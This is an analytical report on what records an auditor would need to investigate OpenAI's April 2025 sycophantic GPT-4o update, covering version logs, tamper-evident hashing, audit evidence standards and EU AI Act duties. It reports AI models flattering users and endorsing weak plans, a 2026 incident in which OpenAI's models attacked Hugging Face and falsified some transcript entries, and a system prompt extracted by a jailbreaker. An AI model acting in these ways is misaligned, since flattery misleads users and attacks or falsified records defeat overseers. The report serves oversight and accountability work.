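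By 18 November 2026, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before it moved to the public. This process is closer to a launch sign-off. OpenAI also said that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, with oversight from a board committee. An auditor would want to know when the group must review a decision, and whether a change in a model's tone could trigger that review.

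InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want companies across the industry to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set capability limit. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this. It would do little about an update like HH, which could make a model more flattering without making it much more capable.

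Outsiders can read all these policies, but to judge whether OpenAI follows them, they would need completed safety cases, with the objections and replies. Some outsiders may soon be closer to making that judgment. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can receive internal material such as training data, saved models and technical documents. The first assessments concern training and internal use, not public launches. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls short of the employee-level access Altman pledged in September.

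Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to request the redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. If the same terms applied to a launch like HH's, a tester's memory of objecting might never become public without a dated message to support it.

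## Records of rollout, rollback and model versions

A signed approval for HH would show what OpenAI had decided to release, but not who received HH, when they stopped receiving it, or what they got instead. Users saw the name "GPT-4o" throughout, so an auditor would need OpenAI's records of what it was running under that name from hour to hour.

### Why "GPT-4o" does not identify a model

OpenAI's model release notes list six updates to GPT-4o between August 2024 and April 2025. The January 2025 update moved the model's training data cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024 and made it use more emoji. Someone who used GPT-4o in December 2024 and again in February 2025 therefore used two different models.

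Developers had slightly better labels, because some model names in OpenAI's API, the service that connects its models to other companies' software, include a date, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. But OpenAI released the March 2025 version there as chatgpt-4o-latest, a name it reassigns to each new version. Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, found it frustrating that OpenAI had announced such a significant change in a single tweet.

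The April version was even harder to study. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reports that it was available only in ChatGPT at launch. Outside researchers therefore couldn't test HH without OpenAI's system prompt, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. This may be one reason there are so few independent measurements of it.

A reply depends on the system prompt, the user's saved memories and personal instructions, and settings that OpenAI controls, as well as the exact model version. For example, in January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on some answers and accidentally shortened its "Extended" setting too. People who had chosen longer reasoning got less of it for more than three weeks, until OpenAI corrected the mistake on 4 February, although the model's name stayed the same.

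### The system-prompt patch

OpenAI monitored HH for two days after the rollout and wrote that the problem was clear by Sunday. The Decoder's report on the rollout quoted Altman as conceding that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery. An auditor should find out exactly when he wrote that, because if it was on the first day, he knew about the complaint well before Sunday.

The public knows the wording of Sunday night's patch only through a leak. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its system prompt. According to *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025), the patch replaced an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe" with one to be warm but honest and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

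A fuller copy in CL4R1T4S's *ChatGPT Personality v2 Change* (2025), part of a collection of leaked prompts, shows that the rest of the passage barely changed. Both versions limited follow-up questions and had the same rule about images. The file dates from the afternoon of 28 April, which fits OpenAI's account of a change late the night before.

System instructions extracted from a model can contain errors or omissions, so the leak is imperfect evidence. But OpenAI confirmed that it had changed the prompt, and its later comments about the "vibe" phrase suggest that the prompt did contain it.

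At first, OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin blamed the prompt, writing that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote. Willison later added a correction to his post, saying that OpenAI had confirmed the "vibe" phrase wasn't the cause and that other observers had reported it was in the prompt long before. If so, the phrase alone can't explain why the model got worse in April. It could still have contributed if HH followed the instruction more closely than GG did. An investigator could check this by testing both models with both prompts.

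The patch also makes measurements from those days hard to interpret. Suppose that HH flattered users in 40% of test conversations with the old prompt and 20% with the new one, and that GG did so in 10% with the new one. These rates are invented. A researcher testing ChatGPT on Saturday would have measured 40%. If OpenAI had moved a third of conversations to GG by Monday night, the same test would have given:

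(2/3 × 20%) + (1/3 × 10%) ≈ 17%

That figure describes neither model. A researcher who didn't know about the patch might credit the rollback with the whole improvement since Saturday, even though 20 of the 23 points came from the new prompt. Anyone who began testing on Monday would also have underestimated how sycophantic HH was at launch.

### Which version came back

OpenAI spread the rollback over about a day to keep the service stable. On Tuesday, Altman posted that the rollback was complete for free users but not yet for paying ones, as quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). For part of that day, a paying user could still have been using HH while a free user had the older version.

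The sources disagree about which older version OpenAI restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, from late March. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article in deeplearning.ai's newsletter, names gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a version from November 2024. OpenAI called it only "the previous GPT‑4o version" in its postmortem, and said in its release notes that it had reverted "the most recent update".

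OpenAI is much more likely to have returned to GG, the March version, than to the November one. The release notes list GPT-4o updates in November, January, March and April, so undoing only the latest would restore the March version. Returning to November would also have undone the January update and removed several months of the model's knowledge. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain that OpenAI didn't go back further than GG because it did not want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. The newsletter gives no source for its claim. Its writer may have picked a dated name from the API, where the March version didn't yet have one.

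The choice matters because GG was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that Altman's complaint about the "last couple" of updates included GG. OpenAI told users that the restored version gave "more balanced responses", but GG could be more balanced than HH and still have a serious problem. OpenAI hasn't published a direct comparison of the two, so outsiders can't tell how much the rollback helped.

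People who date the problem to four days in April are therefore counting only the time HH was fully deployed, although ChatGPT was sycophantic for longer. After the rollback, the release notes list a change to GPT-4o's instructions on image generation on 12 May, but no newly trained version before GPT-5 became the default in August. If the notes are complete, GG was the default for about four months in all. It may also be the GPT-4o baseline for the sycophancy scores in the GPT-5 system card. A study that treated the weeks before and after HH as normal would compare one sycophantic model with another and underestimate the harm from both.

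The problem may be older than GG. Altman received the strange emails about ChatGPT in March, and OpenAI did not release GG until the 27th, so many of the emails probably concerned an earlier version.

### One user from March to May 2025

Ana, an invented user, has a free ChatGPT account with memory switched on. She asks ChatGPT several times about leaving her job to open a candle shop, and later says that it talked her into it. The table shows how much an outsider could work out about which model she was using.

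| Conversation | Likely model and prompt | Record needed to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | The January version, or a trial version | Her A/B test assignments |
| 5 April | The January version or GG | The date OpenAI moved her account to GG |
| 22 April | GG, or HH if she was in its trial | Her A/B test assignments |
| 26 April | HH with the old prompt | The version log |
| 28 April, evening | HH or GG, probably with the new prompt | The time her account switched |
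| 20 May | GG with an unknown prompt, or GPT-4.1 mini | The version log and prompt history |

Only the entry for the 26 April conversation is fairly certain. The entry for 5 April is uncertain because paying users got the March update first and free users were due to get it over the next few weeks, according to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils the enhanced GPT-4o model, offering several improvements for ChatGPT users* (2025). By 20 May, free users who had used up their GPT-4o allowance were getting GPT-4.1 mini instead.

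HH could also have affected Ana after OpenAI withdrew it. Suppose HH called her plan brilliant on 26 April, and ChatGPT saved a memory that she was a gifted entrepreneur. Restoring GG would not by itself delete that memory, so GG might use it in May. If she continued the April conversation, GG's input would also include HH's praise.

If OpenAI had kept the models, prompts and memories, an auditor could send one of Ana's messages to each model 100 times, with everything else unchanged. Suppose 60 of HH's replies endorsed the candle shop and 30 of GG's did. HH would then have doubled her chance of getting an endorsement, but she might well have got one from GG too. Replaying a whole conversation would be harder, because each of Ana's later messages depended on the reply before it.

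### What a deployment record should contain

Every version in the deployment record should have a permanent identifier, such as a hash of its files, that links it to its training records and launch approval. The product can still use a label like "GPT-4o" or "latest" as long as the record shows which version the label referred to at any given time. An identifier for the restored version would have settled the disagreement between the Times and the newsletter.

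The record should also include the full text of every system prompt, the times OpenAI started and stopped using it, and which users received it. It should include the same details for other settings that affect replies, such as reasoning time. Anthropic publishes a dated archive of the prompts for its Claude chat products going back to July 2024, as Willison noted in April 2026. A similar archive for ChatGPT would have provided the wording of the April 2025 patch, which people had to get from a hacker, but it wouldn't have shown which prompt a particular user received.

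Records of rollouts and rollbacks need to show the percentage of conversations on each version at least hourly, with separate figures for free and paying users. OpenAI has published only the start and end dates and the approximate length of the rollback. Hourly shares would help researchers interpret measurements taken while more than one version was in use. In the example above, a second test after two-thirds of conversations had moved to GG would have found flattery in about 13%. Researchers could then use the two results and the shares to calculate the separate rates of 20% for HH and 10% for GG.

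The record should identify which model version produced each reply, because one conversation can involve several models. By October 2025, OpenAI was sending sensitive parts of conversations to different models, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Two models can also share a name on the same day. In August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chat but left the version used for work and coding unchanged, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). The record can omit the conversation because it needs only a time and codes for the account, model and prompt.

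The record should also include the signals that led to a withdrawal, their values, the limits set beforehand and the time someone acted. In a smaller rollback in June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini after less than a week because its automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. But it described the signals for HH only in general terms. If the automated measures for HH had stayed normal while users complained online, OpenAI needed to fix its monitoring as well as its pre-launch tests.

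Finally, the record should list the known faults of the version being restored and the alternatives considered. Restoring GG was itself a launch decision, made in a hurry. It may have been reasonable, since an older version would have been worse at work that many people relied on. But if OpenAI knew that GG was sycophantic, it should have recorded why that was acceptable and for how long, and told users.

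### Release notes since the rollback

OpenAI admitted in the postmortem that it hadn't proactively announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI did so fairly well at first. In June 2025, it warned of occasional drops in audio quality and rare sounds resembling adverts in its note on a new voice mode. In August, when it made GPT-5 warmer, it reported that its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy compared with the previous personality. It gave no scores, but it did report the kind of check that HH's release note lacked.

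OpenAI's model release notes became less informative in 2026. Between January and May, OpenAI published five entries about changes to the style or tone of its chat models, and none listed a limitation. The February entry described replies as "more measured and grounded in tone", which gives little detail about what changed. The notes also have gaps. A copy that runs to 18 August has no entry for the August update to GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI gave that update its own post, with results on factual errors and a link to a system card.

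OpenAI's release notes mentioned flattery again in autumn 2026. The company introduced GPT-6 in ChatGPT on 7 October with a release note that listed no limitations. On 29 October, it updated the model to "reduce overly flattering language", according to the copy of the entry in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The update covered people on the Free and Go plans or using ChatGPT without signing in. On the Plus and Pro plans, it changed only the model that takes over when users reach their message limit. OpenAI may have noticed the flattery only after launch, in which case it could not have warned anyone on 7 October. To find out whether OpenAI kept its promise, an auditor would need a dated list of the faults it knew about on 7 October.

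## How far an auditor can trust the records

A list of faults dated 7 October would help an auditor only if someone had written it by then and nobody had removed anything from it since. The same doubt applies to records of reward weights, test results and approvals. OpenAI would hold nearly all of these records, and an auditor might first see them after a lawsuit or scandal had given the company a motive to alter them.

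### What makes a record good evidence

Financial auditors have the most developed rules for this problem. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. Its standard *AS 1105* requires evidence to be reliable and relevant to the claim. Evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, when it is an original rather than a copy, and when the auditor obtains it directly rather than second-hand. When the company produced the information, the auditor should test its accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them, and check that it is detailed enough for the purpose.

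Interviews alone are not enough to support a conclusion. An auditor can also recalculate a figure or independently repeat a procedure that the company's staff carried out. For a model update, that might mean adding up the logged reward scores or rerunning a test on the saved model. The PCAOB warns that more evidence of the same kind can't make up for poor quality. For example, if twenty employees all heard the same explanation at the same meeting, interviewing all of them adds little to interviewing one.

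A companion standard, the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, covers the files auditors keep on their own work. It doesn't apply to the companies they audit, but its central test suits training records well. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work must be able to understand what the team did and when, what the results were, and who reviewed the work. The file must also include significant information that contradicts the final conclusion, and a team member who disagrees with that conclusion should record the disagreement. For HH, the experienced outsider would be someone like a post-training engineer from another company.

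### The postmortem as evidence

OpenAI's postmortem is not independent evidence, because the company was describing its own failure. This weakness is partly offset by how much of the account counts against OpenAI. A company that only wanted to look good would be unlikely to volunteer that it had launched a model despite its testers' doubts, or that it had no launch test for a behaviour its own rules discouraged. Those admissions deserve more trust than the claim that the offline evaluations had looked good, which makes the launch easier to excuse. Even so, admissions can be selective, because admitting an honest misjudgement could draw attention away from a worse one.

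The post contains no original documents. It summarises the work of several teams under the single byline "OpenAI", so a reader can't tell who supplied which fact or what they had seen. But OpenAI published it a week after the rollout ended, when the people involved could still remember events clearly.

The records are only partly complete. They include facts that complicate OpenAI's account, such as the testers' unease and the lack of evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy. But OpenAI left its list of training changes open-ended, so an auditor could not rule out that an unnamed change mattered most.

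OpenAI's post is unusually detailed about the stages of training, the checks and the dates. An experienced engineer could follow the process from it but could not repeat any of the steps. The table compares the post's main claims with the support for them elsewhere.

| Claim in the postmortem | Support outside the post | How far an auditor could rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| The rollout ended on 25 April and the rollback began on 28 April | Altman's public posts and press reports from the same days | Reliable to within about a day |
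| Some testers had doubts before the launch | A Model Behavior employee's account to the New York Times | Doubts existed, but their wording and timing are uncertain |
| Trial users liked the update | Four employees' accounts to the New York Times | Probably true, by an unknown margin |
| The behaviour tests generally looked good | None | OpenAI's word only |
| The changes weakened the primary reward signal | Research that makes it plausible | A hypothesis, which OpenAI itself called early |

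Outsiders most want to check OpenAI's claim about what made the model sycophantic. The 2 May postmortem is weak evidence for that claim, though it is good evidence of what OpenAI believed and was willing to admit that day. OpenAI wrote in it that it had been "working to fully understand what went wrong" since the rollback, so an auditor should first request whatever the company found afterwards.

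### Making later changes visible

Safeguards for a record work best if they are in place when the record is created. Training software can log the reward settings and scores during the run, and the servers can log which model version produced each reply. Then nobody has to decide whether a result is worth keeping, or remember it months later.

Each log entry needs a timestamp, but a company controls the clocks on its own machines, so the timestamp is only as trustworthy as the people who can change the clock or the file. The hashes suggested earlier for identifying model versions help with both kinds of change. Each hash is calculated from a file's contents, so changing one weight from 0.30 to 0.20 gives a completely different hash. With a modern hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

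Engineers can link the entries in a log by feeding each hash into the next. Suppose HH's launch file had three entries, the reward settings, a tester's note and the approval. Writing H for the hash function:

h₁ = H(reward settings)

h₂ = H(h₁, tester's note)

h₃ = H(h₂, approval)

If someone softened the tester's note after the rollback, h₂ would change, and so would h₃. But a person with access to the whole log could recalculate both and present a new chain with no visible break. To prevent this, the company would send h₃ to an outside body on the day of the launch. The 64-character code doesn't reveal the contents of the files, so the company could send it without giving away trade secrets. An auditor could later recalculate the chain from the files, and a result that differed from the deposited code would show that something in them had changed.

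The deposit also shows that the entries existed by a certain time, but not when someone wrote them. A company could deposit two different sets of pass marks before a test and later show the auditor only the set its model met. Keeping both sets in one chain makes this harder, because the auditor needs every entry to reproduce the final hash.

Retention rules cover the remaining risk, which is that someone deletes the file. The version of AS 1215 that takes effect on 15 December 2026 requires audit firms to keep their files for seven years. Firms have 14 days after releasing a report to assemble the final file, down from 45, according to the SEC, the US securities regulator. After that they may add documents but not remove any, and each addition must carry a date, a name and a reason.

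A 14-day limit would have closed HH's launch file on 9 May 2025, well after the rollback and too late for a product that can fail over a weekend. The part of the file that supports the decision to launch should close when someone approves the launch, and everything later should be marked as an addition.

Auditors' own conduct shows why such rules are necessary. CAQ's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2016 Auditing Cycle* (2019) describes an April 2016 PCAOB alert about the improper alteration of audit files in connection with PCAOB inspections and investigations. If auditors, who check evidence for a living, need that warning, AI engineers facing a lawsuit might need it too.

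None of these safeguards guarantees that a record is true. A hash shows that a file has not changed since the deposit. If an engineer typed the wrong weight or a manager invented a reason for the launch, the file will still match its hash. The hash also cannot reveal a test that nobody logged or a warning that someone gave only in conversation.

An auditor can look for missing training runs by comparing the log with the total computing power used. Suppose the logged runs for an update account for 8,000 processor-hours, but the company's machines spent 10,500 on the project. The other 2,500 might have gone to crashed jobs, or to an experiment left out of the log because someone disliked the result. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend this technique, which they call compute accounting, but say that it is hard to do well. It also would not reveal missing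 emails.

### Checking records against one another

A false or mistaken record is easier to catch when other records describe the same event. Suppose the settings file for HH gives the user-feedback signal a weight of 0.30. Even if the file's hash matches, the auditor shouldn't simply accept that number, because the engineers may have used a different file for the run.

An auditor can settle this from the training log if it stores each signal's score and the total reward. In the earlier example of the weak business plan, a weight of 0.30 would give totals of 0.64 for the frank answer and 0.59 for the flattering one. If the log shows 0.62 for both, the run used a weight of 0.40.

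The auditor would then need to connect that run to the model people used. The hash of the model saved at the end of the run should match the one in the serving log for 25 April. If it doesn't, the settings may belong to a rejected candidate. Messages between engineers could explain a mismatch in the weights. For example, a note from early April about trying a weight of 0.40 on the thumbs signal would suggest an ordinary late change that nobody copied into the settings file.

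An auditor can also check the approval against serving logs. If the share of users on HH rose beyond the trial group before the time on the approval, either the time is wrong or someone signed after the fact. Some conflicts between records are only differences in time zone. Servers often use Coordinated Universal Time, so many logs would show a system-prompt change made at 11 p.m. on Sunday 27 April in San Francisco as 6 a.m. on Monday. AS 1105 requires an auditor who finds conflicting evidence to do the work needed to resolve the conflict and to consider what else it affects. For the April update, the conflicts to resolve would include the differing accounts of whether testers had flagged sycophancy.

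Agreement between records is much weaker evidence if they share an origin. If the training software copies the weight from the settings file to the top of the log, the two will match even when the run used a different weight. Users' saved conversations are incomplete, but they are valuable because OpenAI could not have edited the copies on users' own computers.

### The Hugging Face investigation

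The closest precedent for an outside investigation of OpenAI's records followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the models' actions and reasoning, a separate collection of more than 70,000 messages and files, and free use of a model for the analysis. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

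With this material, the investigators could establish which models had taken part and reconstruct the order of events. They checked the transcripts against the messages by searching the transcripts for the source of each message in a random sample of 100, and estimated that the transcripts covered slightly over 90% of the relevant activity. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

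The first set contained only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, the company ran a broader search and supplied 1,196, including some from the first set. The investigators then substantially revised their report. Under AS 1105, an auditor can't extend findings from specifically selected items to the remaining items, and here OpenAI had selected them. An auditor who received only the test results that OpenAI considered relevant to HH would have the same problem.

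METR also reported that its investigators could not query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They saw no sign that OpenAI had removed anything from the transcripts, but over 7% contained some falsified entries, which automatic logging had recorded faithfully. Every successful case of falsification they found was small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

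The investigators also had so much material that they had to rely on AI tools that made mistakes, and a large amount of data was overlooked for some time. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader objected that the analysis had used a model involved in the incident. Another comment pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data. This extra access improved the evidence, but it didn't make the analysis tool independent of OpenAI.

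OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the investigation. It limited the public report to 30 verbatim extracts of the models' reasoning, so readers see some of that reasoning only in paraphrase. The investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, the redactions had removed nothing important to their conclusions. That assurance is useful, but readers have to take the investigators' word for it because they can't check the originals.

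OpenAI published its own report the same day, as Forlini noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The outside team had not seen OpenAI's report and did not check its claims, and OpenAI had drawn partly on the team's work. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than it might appear.

An investigation of HH could use the same access to raw records and the same method of cross-checking, but it would need a wider scope. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions and excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how well OpenAI had investigated it, which are the two main questions for GPT-4o.

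### Which grade of audit would reach the evidence

Outside access has grown since August. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own risk teams and let them publish without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can still redact some information, such as customer data and model architecture details. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its permission to publish.

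A separate review shows what inside access can add to a company's own account. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and compared it with a risk report the company published in August. METR concluded that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration" in Anthropic's AI development, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could publish. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder for others to check.

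Readers need a way to tell a six-day visit from a year of full access. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each with deeper access than the one before. The table applies their lists of evidence to the two records that matter most for HH. The costs are their very uncertain estimates, and the dates are forecasts from January 2026 that assume early investment.

| Level | Reward mixture | Launch sign-off | Cost | Feasible |
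|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The company's statements about training | Limited information on related decisions | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Samples of training logs and data | Release checklists and decision records | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Detailed logs and the training data | Any decision, plus relevant internal messages | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
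| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs across the company's systems | Several independent teams with full access | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor would see the sign-off for HH. The auditor might also see the reward mixture, if the sample included the right run. An auditor who needed every candidate's weights, or the testers' Slack messages, would probably need AAL-3. Only AAL-4 is designed to catch a company determined to deceive its auditors.

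Brundage and colleagues offer a sample conclusion for AAL-2 that the company followed its release process. That could have been true of OpenAI in April 2025 without being reassuring, because its process had no test for sycophancy. The auditor would also have to judge whether the process was good enough, which the proposal allows for. The risks it covers include unintended model behaviour, addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm, so a flattering update would fall within its scope even though it fell outside OpenAI's framework for severe risks.

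Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably benefit if companies adopted it. This is a reason to question how much auditing they recommend, but it has little bearing on which records an auditor would need.

### Objections to keeping more records

The cost of an audit is a serious objection for small developers, but a $1 million audit would come to a fifth of a cent per user for a company with 500 million weekly users. The volume of material may be harder to manage. During the Hugging Face investigation, three people used roughly $400,000 of AI processing in six days and still could not check everything by hand.

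Sampling can reduce the work. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 logged training runs don't match their settings files. A random sample of 59 runs has about a 95% chance of including at least one mismatch:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95%

The answer would be almost the same for 10,000 runs. But if only one of the 1,000 runs had an altered record, the same sample would have about a 6% chance of including it. An auditor should therefore sample the routine runs and examine in full the few that matter most, such as HH's final run.

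Detailed records can also give a false impression of precision. A weight of 0.30 looks exact, but it doesn't measure how much flattery it caused. METR (2026) found a similar weakness in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which cited a survey about the use of its model. METR judged that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and how its questions were framed. The remedy is to report the uncertainty with the number. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion and to withdraw the conclusion when those assumptions no longer hold, which could happen at a chatbot's next update.

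The objection that record-keeping discourages candour is harder to answer. A tester who knows that a lawyer may one day quote her notes in court may write that a model "feels slightly off" when she means that it will tell sick people what they want to hear. She may also raise the concern by phone, leaving no written record. More thorough record-keeping could therefore leave an auditor with less information, despite the extra documents.

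Automatic logs avoid part of this problem because they record reward weights and version histories whether or not anyone is willing to write them down. For objections and approvals, a company can attach consequences to missing records. Under AS 1215, auditors who discover a gap in their files can't fill it with an oral explanation alone. A company could likewise refuse to launch a model until its sign-off included a written reply to every objection. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

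These measures can get people to write something, but they can't ensure candor. Outside investigators also face pressure to be less candid. METR acknowledged that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, although it stood by its findings. For a launch, it would probably help to ask testers for examples more than for opinions. A tester who attached three of HH's replies to the form would have recorded the problem without having to name it.

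## Who can require the records to be kept or produced

If a tester had attached three of HH's replies to a form, the form would help an outsider only if OpenAI kept it and could be made to hand it over. Creating, keeping and producing a record are separate legal duties, and a company can have one without the others. A subpoena can make OpenAI hand over only records that still exist, so it can't recover a note that a tester never wrote or that someone properly deleted a year earlier.

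The most useful records for explaining the April update are the reward mixture, the change log, the test results and the launch sign-off. The European Union has the most extensive requirements for developers to create and keep such records. In the United States, regulators and injured users rely mostly on the power to demand records that already exist.

### What EU law requires a developer to write down

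The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models such as GPT-4o separately from the products built on them, such as ChatGPT. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a developer must draw up technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including the evaluation results, and keep it up to date. The developer must provide this documentation if requested by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Annex XI to the Act lists the minimum contents, including the main design choices, the reasons for them and what the model is designed to optimise for.

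The last item sounds like a description of the reward mixture, but a developer could probably satisfy it with very little detail. The *Model Documentation Form* that comes with the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, recommends about 400 words on the whole training process and another 200 on how and why the developer made its key choices. The form's sample answer describes post-training as training "on a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs" (ten passes through the data). OpenAI could have written much the same sentence about HH whether the thumbs signal had a weight of 0.05, 0.50 or zero.

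The form is also a poor record of changes to a model. It has fields for a unique model name, a list of the publicly available versions and evidence of the model's authenticity. For that evidence, a company can give a hash if it distributes the model as files, or a web address if it offers the model as an online service. The company can replace the model behind an address without changing the address, as OpenAI did repeatedly with GPT-4o.

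The form has no space for test results, although Article 53 requires them. Companies that sign the Code separately agree to describe their systemic risk evaluations and the results, and to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, which might include a launch sign-off. But these commitments would cover HH's personality tests, or the testers' doubts, only if sycophancy counted as a systemic risk.

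The rules on keeping documentation are stronger. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires a developer to update its documentation when a new model version makes it outdated, and to keep the earlier documents until ten years after the model first went on the market. An auditor could then compare what a company wrote before and after an update. The chapter also requires protection against "unintended alterations", which would cover a careless overwrite better than a deliberate edit.

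### Updates and older models

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run, and everything the developer does to it afterwards as part of the same model. A post-training update like HH would therefore not be a new model, but the developer would have to keep the documentation current and, for the most advanced models, continue assessing the risks. This makes it harder for a company to avoid new paperwork by calling an update minor, but leaves some room to postpone its duties by calling the update a version of an old model.

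The EU AI Act gives developers of models that went on the EU market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and left ChatGPT almost 18 months before that deadline, so the Act is unlikely to lead to many records about HH.

The same reading could delay the duties for some newer models. If a company released a model under a new name in 2026 but built it from a pre-training run already used for a 2024 model, it could argue that the 2027 deadline applied. The Guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on the Act's meaning.

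The current rules can be illustrated with GPT-6, which OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT in October 2026 and changed three weeks later to make it less flattering. Unless the model comes from an older pre-training run, the documentation duty has applied since its release. OpenAI would have to update the file if the change made any of it inaccurate. But if OpenAI had originally recorded only that it trained the model on human preferences, that entry would still be accurate after the change, and the file would contain nothing about the flattery.

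### Whether sycophancy is a covered risk

The Act's heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life and report serious incidents.

The Code singles out four risks. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch responsible-AI organisation, lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. Sycophancy is closest to manipulation, but manipulation in the Code means a strategic effort to distort what people believe or do, and nobody has claimed that OpenAI or anyone else used HH for that.

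Public health is a more promising basis. Developers who sign the Code must consider risks beyond the four listed, including risks to public health. An analysis on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's website, concludes that systemic risks may include risks to public mental health and names sycophancy as a tendency that can reinforce harmful behaviour. ChatGPT has 500 million weekly users, so even a small effect on those with psychosis or depression could affect many people.

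The main legal obstacle is that a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A company could point out that small, old models flatter people too. A regulator could answer that flattery is more dangerous from a model that remembers details of a user's life, argues well and reaches hundreds of millions of people. The regulator's argument seems reasonable, but a developer that left sycophancy out of its risk assessment would have a credible defence.

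A serious injury could force the developer to explain what happened even if its risk assessment had left out sycophancy. Under the Code, the developer must report serious harm to someone's mental or physical health if the model directly or indirectly led to it. The report is due within 15 days of the developer learning of the model's involvement, or within 10 days if someone died. A final report, including a root cause analysis, is due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

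If these rules had applied in April 2025, someone had suffered serious harm, and the rollback completed on 29 April had resolved the incident, OpenAI's final report would have been due by 28 June. The deadline would have been useful because the postmortem of 2 May offered only an "early assessment" of the cause. But the report would have gone to the AI Office, not the public. OpenAI would not have had to file one if HH had praised thousands of bad business plans without causing serious harm.

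When OpenAI released HH, the Act already banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if they distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban has been in force since February 2025 and covers harmful effects as well as harmful intentions. The European Commission applies it to every AI system, regardless of when the system went on the market. The ban could conceivably cover a chatbot that encouraged a user's delusions, but it doesn't require developers to record how they trained the model.

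### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. According to its *Article 91* page, it can request a developer's documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. It must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline. It can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

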